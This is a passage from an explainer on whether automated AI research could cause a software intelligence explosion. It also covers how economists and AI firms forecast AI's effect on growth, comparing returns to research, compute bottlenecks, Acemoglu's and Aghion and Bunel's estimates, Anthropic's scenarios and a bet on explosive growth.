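Each time efficiency doubles, the automated researchers get twice as much done per month. The next doubling requires 2^(1 ÷ r) times as much work as the last. If r is 1, the work also doubles, so every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. If r is 2, the work rises by only 41%, so the next doubling takes 29% less time. If r is 0.5, the work quadruples, so the next doubling takes twice as long.

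Eth and Davidson estimate that the efficiency of language models has recently doubled about every six months. The next table shows how long ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, would take if the first one took six months and r stayed constant. The estimates of r are from Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which includes his own and those of earlier researchers.

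| Evidence | r | Range | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 10.3 years |
| Mostly language models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 4.1 years |
| Computer vision (Forethought) | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 3.1 years |
| Language models, earlier estimate | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 1.7 years |

Eth and Davidson's own estimate is a range of 1 to 4, with no central value. Most of the ranges include values both above and below 1, so we cannot tell from the data whether progress would accelerate or slow down.

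Researchers estimate r by comparing two growth rates. Tadepalli estimates that AI became 2.5 times as efficient each year while research staff grew 2.4-fold, or 1.33 doublings of efficiency for 1.24 doublings of staff. But AI companies also rapidly increased the computing power they used for experiments. If the added computing power contributed to the progress, a ratio based on staff alone overstates what additional researchers would achieve without it.

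### The compute bottleneck

Researchers usually have to test a new training method by running it, so a million automated researchers might spend most of their time waiting for computers. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines this objection with the formula that economists use for weak links:

speed of progress = (a × C^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ)^(1 ÷ ρ)

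C is computing power, L is the amount of research labor and a is the weight on compute. All three quantities are relative to today, so C = L = 1 gives a speed of 1. Here ρ, which again equals (σ − 1) ÷ σ, measures how well extra thinking can make up for a shortage of compute. When ρ is negative, compute limits progress however much labor there is. If C stays at 1 and L becomes unlimited, the maximum speed is

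a^(1 ÷ ρ)

The table uses a weight of 0.5.

| ρ | σ | Speed with 1,000× labor | With 1,000,000× labor | Maximum speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2× | 2× | 2× |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.9× | 5.6× | 5.7× |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10× | 24× | 32× |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 18× | 109× | 1,024× |
| 0 | 1 | 32× | 1,000× | None |

Changing ρ from −0.4 to −0.1 raises the maximum speed of progress from about six times today's pace to about a thousand times. Compute's weight matters just as much. At ρ = −0.2, the maximum is 4 times today's pace if the weight is 0.75, and 1,024 times if it is 0.25. Progress would also slow after reaching its maximum speed, because ideas would keep getting harder to find while research output could no longer grow.

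Economists' estimates of ρ for other industries range from −1.2 to −0.15. Forethought thinks ρ for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0. The economists' estimates come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varied only about twofold, and they measure the effect of more workers, not smarter ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every employee were as good as the company's best.

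Researchers can also save compute by running smaller experiments and stopping bad ones early. Over the past decade, the largest models have grown faster than the supply of chips, so the world can run fewer experiments close to their size. Yet algorithmic progress has not slowed down, which is evidence against the objection that only experiments of that size are informative.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to estimate σ from spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers between 2014 and 2024, and the companies shifted their spending towards it. This gives a σ of 2.58, which would mean that labor and compute replace each other easily. But the largest models also grew, so experiments near their size became more expensive. When Whitfill and Wu counted these experiments instead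 of raw compute, σ fell to about zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

They had only 27 observations and no direct data on research compute. They assumed research compute was always one-third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. By a later estimate, experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year and final training runs only 10%. The two sources may define research differently, but a discrepancy that large is a good reason to distrust both values of σ.

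Erdil considers the bottleneck serious. He argues that researchers need experiments and real-world data as well as ideas, and that many important methods work only at a large scale. He also thinks a researcher's job is too messy for AI to automate much sooner than other remote work. He gives about a 10% chance that, within a decade, algorithmic progress will become ten times as fast for at least a few months while the world's stock of compute no more than doubles.

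Forethought gives a 10–40% chance of a more extreme event, in which software improvements multiply effective training compute by 100,000 in less than a year. Effective compute would have to double about every 22 days. The two sides therefore disagree more about how much progress would happen before compute limited it than about whether compute is a constraint.

### What the evidence of 2026 shows

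AI companies now report large gains from using AI in their own research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says AI is already speeding up the company's work, although AI cannot yet design its own successor without people. Lines of code merged per engineer per day at Anthropic rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.

Anthropic's automation index covers more than coding. The company divided its model research into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each one. In September 2026 it reported that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The company used its own models for the ratings and did not publish the category scores, so outsiders cannot check the result.

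The share has risen from 1% to 26%, but by Amdahl's law research would be only 1.35 times as fast even if that 26% took no time at all. Claude also helps with the rest, so the true gain may be larger. METR found that Anthropic's capability index has recently risen 1.9 times as fast as before, just short of a doubling.

Ramez Naam is more skeptical. His 16-minute estimate for OpenAI's agents suggests that people still do most of the difficult work. If Imas and Garicano are right about the role of spending, some of Anthropic's acceleration would disappear if spending growth slowed.

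Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to calculate whether the feedback loop could sustain itself. They define *self-sustaining acceleration* as capability growth that speeds up without any growth in human labor or compute. Their condition is

return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

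Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research, which is close to r, at 1. From Epoch's data, they estimate that each doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the next doubling to come just as quickly, those 4.5 points must double research productivity, or raise it by about 15% per point. They estimate the actual gain at 9% per point, so each doubling of efficiency raises research productivity by only about half. This feedback speeds up progress but is not yet strong enough to keep it accelerating.

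The gap between the estimated and required gains is smaller than the uncertainty. The estimate of 9% per index point compounds to a fourfold gain over 16 points, about what Anthropic reported from a staff survey on Claude Mythos Preview. If the true gain were twofold, the top of the range in METR's survey of technical workers, the gain per point would be only 4.4%. On the other hand, Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms improve threefold a year but also cite an estimate of tenfold, which would cut the required gain to about 7% per point and reverse their conclusion.

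In a note on the paper, two of the economists call the calculation "very loose and meant to be a first draft" (METR, 2026). They say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The paper reports that the gain per point has been increasing.

Tadepalli's late-October analysis separates two kinds of progress. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and *efficiency* is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of compute. If only efficiency improves, the tasks humans still do limit research, while if only capability improves, companies have to spread the same compute over more tasks. A software intelligence explosion therefore requires returns above 1 for both.

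The return for efficiency is 1.07, as in the table above, and the return for capability is 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of cases. He warns that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion. The main uncertainty is how fast AI becomes cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance. An explosion never occurred with the slowest fifth of values for that rate, but occurred 85% of the time with the fastest fifth.

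The capability figure depends on how long research tasks are. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work, slightly more than the half that Boaz Barak assumed for industry in general. But he takes the lengths from 96 tasks in METR's test suite, which METR did not choose to represent a researcher's week. His model leaves out compute for experiments, so he cannot use it to answer Erdil's main objection. It also omits the possibility that AI will have superhuman judgment about which ideas to pursue, which could make progress faster.

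### How much would reach the wider economy?

A software intelligence explosion could happen without an explosion in economic output. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish *narrow* capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from *broad* ones, which raise output elsewhere. An AI system can test a faster algorithm within minutes and learn from the result. Nobody can check a management decision or a new teaching method that quickly, so training data for such work may stay scarce. AI progress could then accelerate in programming and mathematics while continuing at its old pace in most other jobs.

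Suppose, more optimistically, that a burst of progress gave the world unlimited AI for all cognitive work on a computer. If the displaced workers stay idle, the weak-links formula gives an eventual gain of 50% at σ = 0.5 or 19% at σ = 0.3. The effect on annual growth would depend on how long businesses took to adopt the AI.

| Years to spread through the economy | Extra growth per year, σ = 0.5 | Extra growth per year, σ = 0.3 |
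|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 19% |
| 5 | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| 10 | 4.1% | 1.8% |
| 20 | 2.0% | 0.9% |

If adoption takes twenty years, cutting the research behind it from five years to five months makes little difference to annual growth. Even the fastest case produces only a single jump, after which growth returns to its old rate unless AI also improves the physical part of the economy.

Better software could help there too, by designing robots, planning factories and choosing which experiments to run, but the physical steps would still take time. If factories replace a fifteenth of their machines each year, half the machines will still be old after seven and a half years, however good the new designs are. A drug trial that follows patients for five years can't finish sooner, however quickly AI finds the drug.

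The economy can also feed back into AI. Better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips, which make AI better. Cunningham and colleagues say that this loop already operates within AI companies, although investors still finance much of the spending because they expect future returns. The loop can run within a company even if AI has not raised GDP.

Erdil expects a similar loop to matter most for the whole economy. He doubts a software-only explosion but finds an economic one plausible, because a growing economy could supply the chips, data and equipment that automated researchers would otherwise lack. He thinks an economic explosion can begin only after AI has automated much of the economy. Erdil and Besiroglu note that China has sustained growth of about 10% a year and reached about 15% in a single year, so 30% growth would require building factories, power plants and machines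 about twice as fast as China did in its fastest year.

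## What forecasts of AI's economic impact assume and predict

Official forecasters expect little change in growth. The US Congressional Budget Office and the Federal Reserve both project less than 2% a year for the next decade, and Goldman Sachs projects just over 2%, according to *AI's phony war?*. Estimates of AI's contribution to growth vary far more. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects fourteen, which range from 0.07 to about 30 percentage points a year. Some are for total factor productivity and others for output per hour or GDP, but this explains little of the range. Most of it comes from different assumptions about how much work AI can do, how quickly firms adopt it, how well it can replace other inputs and whether it speeds up research.

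### One formula, two answers

The lowest estimate is by Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT. His 2024 paper and one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel from the same year use the same formula, an application of Hulten's theorem:

TFP gain = exposed share of tasks × share of those worth automating × cost saving × labor's share

A task is exposed if AI could do it or speed it up considerably. The formula includes labor's share of the value because AI saves wages but doesn't change the task's other costs. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists the inputs of both papers.

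| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Exposed tasks worth automating | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Cost saving on those tasks | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labor's share of the value | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | 10 |

Acemoglu's inputs give 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. Aghion and Bunel's give 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.068, or about 0.7 points a year. No input differs by more than a factor of three, but multiplied together, the differences make the second estimate about ten times the first.

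Acemoglu took his 23% from a study of computer vision, which firms usually have to fit to each workplace. Language models need less fitting, so the true share could be higher. But he suspects his total is too high, because the early evidence on savings comes from tasks that are easy to learn. He lowers the ten-year gain to 0.53% to allow for harder tasks, where a good decision depends on context. The same objection applies more strongly to Aghion and Bunel, who assume larger savings on far more tasks.

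Aghion and Bunel also estimated from historical comparisons that AI would raise annual productivity growth by 0.8 percentage points if it matched the computer boom in the United States, and by 1.3 points if it matched electrification in Europe in the 1920s.

In an earlier estimate, from 2023, Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek assumed that AI would make cognitive workers 30% more productive and that these workers produce 60% of output, which gives a gain of 18%. This calculation leaves out adoption, in effect giving every cognitive worker the full benefit. If AI affected only 23% of cognitive work, using Acemoglu's figure, the gain would be about 4%.

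None of these estimates allows for AI that keeps improving after the forecast. Acemoglu's figure is best read as what the AI of 2023 would add if businesses took ten years to adopt it. He evidently doesn't rule out much larger effects from later systems. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) reports that in July 2026 he was among more than 200 economists, executives and researchers who signed an open letter about an economic transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution".

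### Anthropic's three scenarios

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's research institute, allows for improvements in AI. It starts from an estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14% of the economy's tasks and that people used it for a tenth of that work, or 1.4% of all work. It then follows three paths to the start of 2030, without assigning them probabilities, and sets σ to 0.5 in each.

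| Start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| AI use that replaces a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| TFP, above the path without AI | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| Capital stock, above the path without AI | 2.3% | 13.8% | 56.3% |
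| GDP, above the path without AI | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labor's share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

A formula like Acemoglu's gives almost exactly the same TFP gains. For the substantial scenario, 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, where 0.6 is labor's share and 0.45 is the logarithm of a 57% productivity gain. By 2030, even the modest scenario's gain slightly exceeds Acemoglu's ten-year gain.

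GDP rises more than twice as much as TFP because firms also install more machines and computers. In the extreme scenario, the increase in capital is hard to believe. The model's capital stock is normally worth about 3.5 years of GDP, so increasing it by 56% would cost nearly two years of GDP. Doing that between mid-2026 and 2030 would require extra investment of roughly half of GDP every year, whereas Western countries normally invest about a fifth. The substantial scenario would require about 14% of GDP a year on top of the usual amount.

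Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that saving at historical rates would supply less capital than they assume. They argue that much of this capital would be computers, which investors worldwide could finance and companies could build within a year or two. That makes faster investment plausible, but not necessarily investment on the scale they assume.

AI's effect on research adds almost nothing to the growth that Korinek and colleagues forecast. Even in their extreme scenario, the economy's stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger in 2030 than it would have been without AI, because new ideas accumulate slowly and physical tasks still delay research. But they assume AI's productivity gains rather than model them, and those assumed gains already include any acceleration in AI research. They also leave out advances in robotics, which is the main reason their forecasts stop at 2030.

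They also surveyed 10,980 American adults, whose median answers implied GDP growth close to that in the substantial scenario. The survey measures public opinion and is not evidence about the economy. Respondents were divided, with about 30% expecting AI to save no time even on tasks that suit it and 49% expecting it to cut the time by at least half.

### Forecasts of 10% and more

People in the AI industry have made much bolder forecasts. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) collects several. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in *The New York Times* in February 2026 that AI could push growth to about 10–15% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in "Situational Awareness" that the decade ahead "could see economic growth rates of 30%/year and beyond".

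Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, posted that people should expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s, and Elon Musk endorsed the post. Moll and Imas interpret this as growth of 100% a year. It could also mean, say, three doublings in ten years, which would require 23% a year. These readings are too far apart for the forecast to be of much use in planning for the 2030s.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports that Amodei also suggested in 2025 that unemployment could reach 10–20% within five years. His two forecasts are compatible, since his company's extreme scenario combines growth of 15.4% with unemployment of 11.9%. The scenario shows what would have to happen for him to be right, but it is not a prediction.

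Epoch AI makes a more explicit case for explosive growth with GATE, its model of the world economy. With the model's standard settings, growth could exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks, and would pass 30% a year once it has automated about 50–70%, according to *AI and explosive growth redux*. The model does include weak links, with a σ of about 0.6.

GATE's dates assume a planner who invests whatever is best for society in the long run. In 2025 that would have been about $25 trillion, nearly a quarter of world output and far more than anyone invested in AI. The model is therefore more informative about what heavy investment could achieve than about when those results will arrive. Erdil, its lead author, has said he does not expect average US growth of 30% over the next ten years.

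Forecasts can also start from actual investment. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) estimate that, to spend as much on AI as they do, companies must expect between 5 and 58 percentage points of extra GDP growth in total by 2030. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment, Productivity Growth*, Jessica Wachter compares the low end, which assumes that no further boom follows, with the IT boom of the 1990s. These estimates are based on investors' expectations, which were often wrong in the late 1990s.

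### Levels before growth rates

The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas expect AI's capabilities to keep improving very quickly but consider economic growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10–15 years. They suggest first estimating how much richer people will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate. If income doubles in that time, for example, it grows by about 4.7% a year, because 2^(1/15) ≈ 1.047.

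| Annual growth | Income after 15 years | Income after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.3× | 1.8× |
| 4.7% | 2× | 4× |
| 10% | 4.2× | 17× |
| 15% | 8.1× | 66× |
| 30% | 51× | 2,620× |
| 100% | 32,768× | About a billion× |

Growth would also take time to speed up. If it stayed at 2% for the first five years, it would have to average 6.1% over the next ten for income to double on schedule.

In a passage quoted in AEI's *Transformative growth with AI is likely. Explosive growth is science fiction*, the economist Matt Clancy similarly says that growth of 20% a year would fit into a decade about 90 years of ordinary progress, the time it took people to go from covered wagons to rockets.

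The exercise protects well against careless forecasts, but it mostly replaces one intuition with another. Few Americans in 1870 would have predicted that incomes would rise about 21-fold by 2024. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, Tamay Besiroglu points out that growth accelerated enormously after the invention of farming and again after the Industrial Revolution. Those accelerations took far longer than 15 years, so they are better evidence that explosive growth is possible than that it will come soon.

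Converting an eventual gain in output into an annual growth rate also requires guessing how quickly AI will be adopted. If AI made tasks worth 25% of output unlimited, the weak-links formula gives an eventual gain of 33% at σ = 0.5 or 7.5% at σ = 0.2. Spread over five years, the larger gain adds about 5.9 percentage points to annual growth and the smaller one about 1.4. Over twenty years, they add only about 1.4 and 0.4. A 33% gain over twenty years therefore raises annual growth by about as much as a 7.5% gain over five.

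The same formula gives the share of tasks that AI would have to make unlimited for the economy to grow 10% a year for a decade. Output would end up 2.6 times as large, compared with 1.2 times at 2% growth, so AI would have to make it about 2.1 times what it would otherwise be. At σ = 0.5, tasks worth 53% of output would have to become unlimited within the ten years, and at σ = 0.2, tasks worth 95%. New machines and better technology in the rest of the economy would reduce those shares, but cheap software alone would fall far short of them.

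### Five assumptions and a bet

Moll and Imas argue that double-digit growth requires five things at once:

1. AI automates work quickly and throughout the economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on whatever AI produces, instead of shifting their spending to things that still need human work or scarce materials.
3. Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much of the gain.
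5. AI automates research, and technology improves explosively.

The second condition is the weak-links problem again. Anthropic's extreme scenario helps test the third. In that scenario, workers' total income is only 0.5% higher than it would have been without AI, while income from capital is 81% higher, so nearly all the extra output goes to people who own capital. They could spend it on more data centers and factories, which the scenario requires anyway. If they hesitated because other customers had no extra money to spend, growth would be lower. Korinek and colleagues leave this kind of slump out of their model.

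The fifth condition is probably too strict. The extreme scenario, which assumes very rapid progress in AI itself, reaches 15.4% growth with almost no contribution from faster research in the wider economy. A single year of such growth may therefore be possible without an explosion in technology. Sustaining it for a decade would be much harder, because firms can automate existing office work only once.

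Moll and Imas suggest 4–5% annual growth as a more reasonable baseline, though they stress that they are very uncertain. That would be more than twice the usual American rate. They think AI insiders may expect more because they want it to be true, or because they extrapolate from what they see around them. People at a company whose revenue grows twelvefold in a year probably see 10% economic growth as modest.

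Moll has also bet on his view. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms, which the participants agreed in August. Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033,

real US GDP per person ≥ 1.15 × its highest level up to a year earlier

This excludes a rebound from a recession, and only human beings count as people under the terms. At odds of four to one, the bet is fair if the chance of such growth is 20%. Presumably Moll and Ho think the chance is lower and their opponents think it is higher.

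In the extreme scenario, MacAskill's side would win the bet around the start of 2030. Korinek and colleagues measure growth in logarithms, so their 15.4% equals about 16.6% in ordinary terms, or slightly more than 16% per person. But the bet is a poor test of Moll and Imas's article, because Moll would still win if income per person grew by 12% every year until 2033, even though such growth would show the article's argument was wrong.

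### Why rapid progress need not mean rapid growth

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger and colleagues tried to separate forecasts about AI from forecasts about the economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate forecasting) and 401 members of the public.

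Participants first forecast growth without any conditions, and every group's median forecast was 2.5% a year. They then forecast growth separately for slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, can compress years of research into months or days, and can control robots that help in any home or factory. A capability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as people are today.

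Even then, economists expected growth of only 3.5%. Of the four groups, only the AI experts expected more than 4%, according to *How fast is AI going to develop?*. Moderate progress, in which AI can do almost any freelance programming job that takes a person five days, added just 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to their growth forecasts.

The next table compares what the main forecasts assume.

| Forecast | Work AI can do | Adoption | Substitution | Research feedback | Result |
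|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% of tasks | 23% of those in ten years | Not modeled | None | TFP growth +0.07 points |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% of tasks | 50% of those in ten years | Not modeled | None | TFP growth +0.68 points |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 30% of tasks by 2030 | 40% of that work | σ = 0.5 | Very small | 5.4% GDP growth |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 50% of tasks by 2030 | 60% of that work | σ = 0.5 | Very small | 15.4% GDP growth |
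| GATE | Most tasks within two decades | Depends on compute | σ ≈ 0.6 | Included | 30% growth by 2035 |
| Moll and Imas | Explosive progress | Slow | Limited | Doubtful | 4–5% growth |
| Economists surveyed, rapid progress | Most tasks by 2030 | Each person's own judgment | Own judgment | Own judgment | 3.5% GDP growth |

The economists forecast growth of 3.5%, less than a quarter of the rate in Anthropic's extreme scenario, even though they assumed far more capable AI. Anthropic's scenario has no robots, and AI can affect only half of all tasks. The economists' reasons for their forecast included slow adoption, an aging population, political responses and shortages of infrastructure.

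Adoption alone could explain most of the difference. Suppose AI could help with all cognitive work, which is about 62% of all work by Korinek and colleagues' measure, and was as productive as in their extreme scenario. If its use rose from 10% to 60% of that work, TFP would rise by about 15% (0.6 × 0.62 × 0.5 × 0.8). This would add about 4 percentage points a year to TFP growth if it took three and a half years, and about 0.7 points a year if it took twenty.

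Aghion and Bunel estimate that output per hour eventually rises about 1.5 times as much as TFP, because firms also invest more. Total growth would then be about 8% in the first case and 3% in the second. So an economist and an AI executive could agree on what AI will be able to do in 2030 and still make very different growth forecasts.

Karger and colleagues calculated that most of the spread in long-run forecasts came from different beliefs about what very capable AI would do to the economy. Cunningham had argued instead that people mainly disagree about how fast AI will improve.

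Disagreements about how likely rapid progress is and how much growth it would bring can also reinforce each other. Suppose two forecasters both expect 2% growth without rapid progress. If one gives rapid progress a 10% chance and expects it to bring 3% growth, their overall forecast is 2.1%. If the other gives it a 40% chance and expects 10% growth, theirs is 5.2%. Adopting only the second forecaster's probability would raise the first's forecast to 2.4%, and adopting only the second's growth estimate would raise it to 2.8%. These separate increases add up to 1 percentage point, so most of the 3.1-point gap appears only when both beliefs change.

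The survey's result may also overstate how much people agree about AI. The scenarios describe AI's capabilities in 2030, but the long-run forecasts extend to 2050. If one person assumes that progress stops in 2030 and another that it keeps accelerating for twenty years, the resulting difference in their forecasts would appear in the survey as a disagreement about economics.

### What would tell the forecasts apart

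Some of these forecasts have dates, but some numbers in the table are harder to observe than others. The 2028 figures follow from the growth curves that Korinek and colleagues use.

| Date | Measure | Values that separate the forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2028 | Share of work done with AI | Modest 2.2%, substantial 3.9%, extreme 7.5% |
| Start of 2030 | Share of work done with AI | Modest 4%, substantial 12%, extreme 30% |
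| Start of 2030 | GDP growth over the past year | Modest 2.4%, substantial 5.4%, extreme 15.4% |
| End of 2033 | Real GDP per person | 15% above its highest level up to a year earlier |
| 2034 | TFP gain from AI since 2024 | Acemoglu 0.66%, Aghion and Bunel 6.8% |

GDP data won't help much to distinguish between Anthropic's scenarios before 2028, because they diverge almost entirely after 2027. According to *AI Forecasting*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee gave 90% odds that US growth would stay below 3.5% in 2026. If he is right, that will count against hardly any of the forecasts here, since few of them predicted a boom so soon.

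The amount of work people do with AI should be an earlier sign, but it is harder to measure because no agency counts tasks. Korinek and colleagues estimated the 1.4% figure for 2026 from how people use Claude and from the Census Bureau's surveys of firms. Researchers would have to repeat the estimate in the same way each year, and even then an error of one or two percentage points could lead them to mistake the modest scenario for the substantial one in 2028, or the reverse.

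Wages may give a clearer signal of AI's impact than total employment. In the substantial scenario, pay for cognitive work is 0.3% lower by 2030 than it would have been without AI, while pay in other occupations is 5.9% higher. In the extreme scenario, pay for cognitive work is 11.5% lower and pay in other occupations is 34% higher. An ordinary recession would be unlikely to raise electricians' pay so much relative to office workers'.

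The share of adults who work or look for work is less useful, because it is likely to fall as the population ages. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* reports that economists expected it to drop from 62.6% to 59.2% by 2050 even if AI progressed slowly. If it fell to 59% by 2030 without a recession, aging would not explain the drop well. The economists' range for 2030 under rapid AI progress was 54.7% to 62.3%.

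The difference between Acemoglu's forecast and Aghion and Bunel's will be the hardest to settle. Nobody can observe what TFP would have been without AI, and Acemoglu's 0.07 points a year is smaller than ordinary revisions to the data. An extra 0.7 points a year would be noticeable over a decade, but economists would still have to rule out other causes.

Investment should be the earliest sign of explosive growth. In GATE, spending on the world's supply of compute may exceed 10% of world GDP, about fifty times its starting level. The extreme scenario would also require American investment to rise far above its usual fifth of GDP well before 2030. If investment stays near its normal share through 2028, the economy will not have enough new capital for 15% growth by 2030, however capable the AI systems are.
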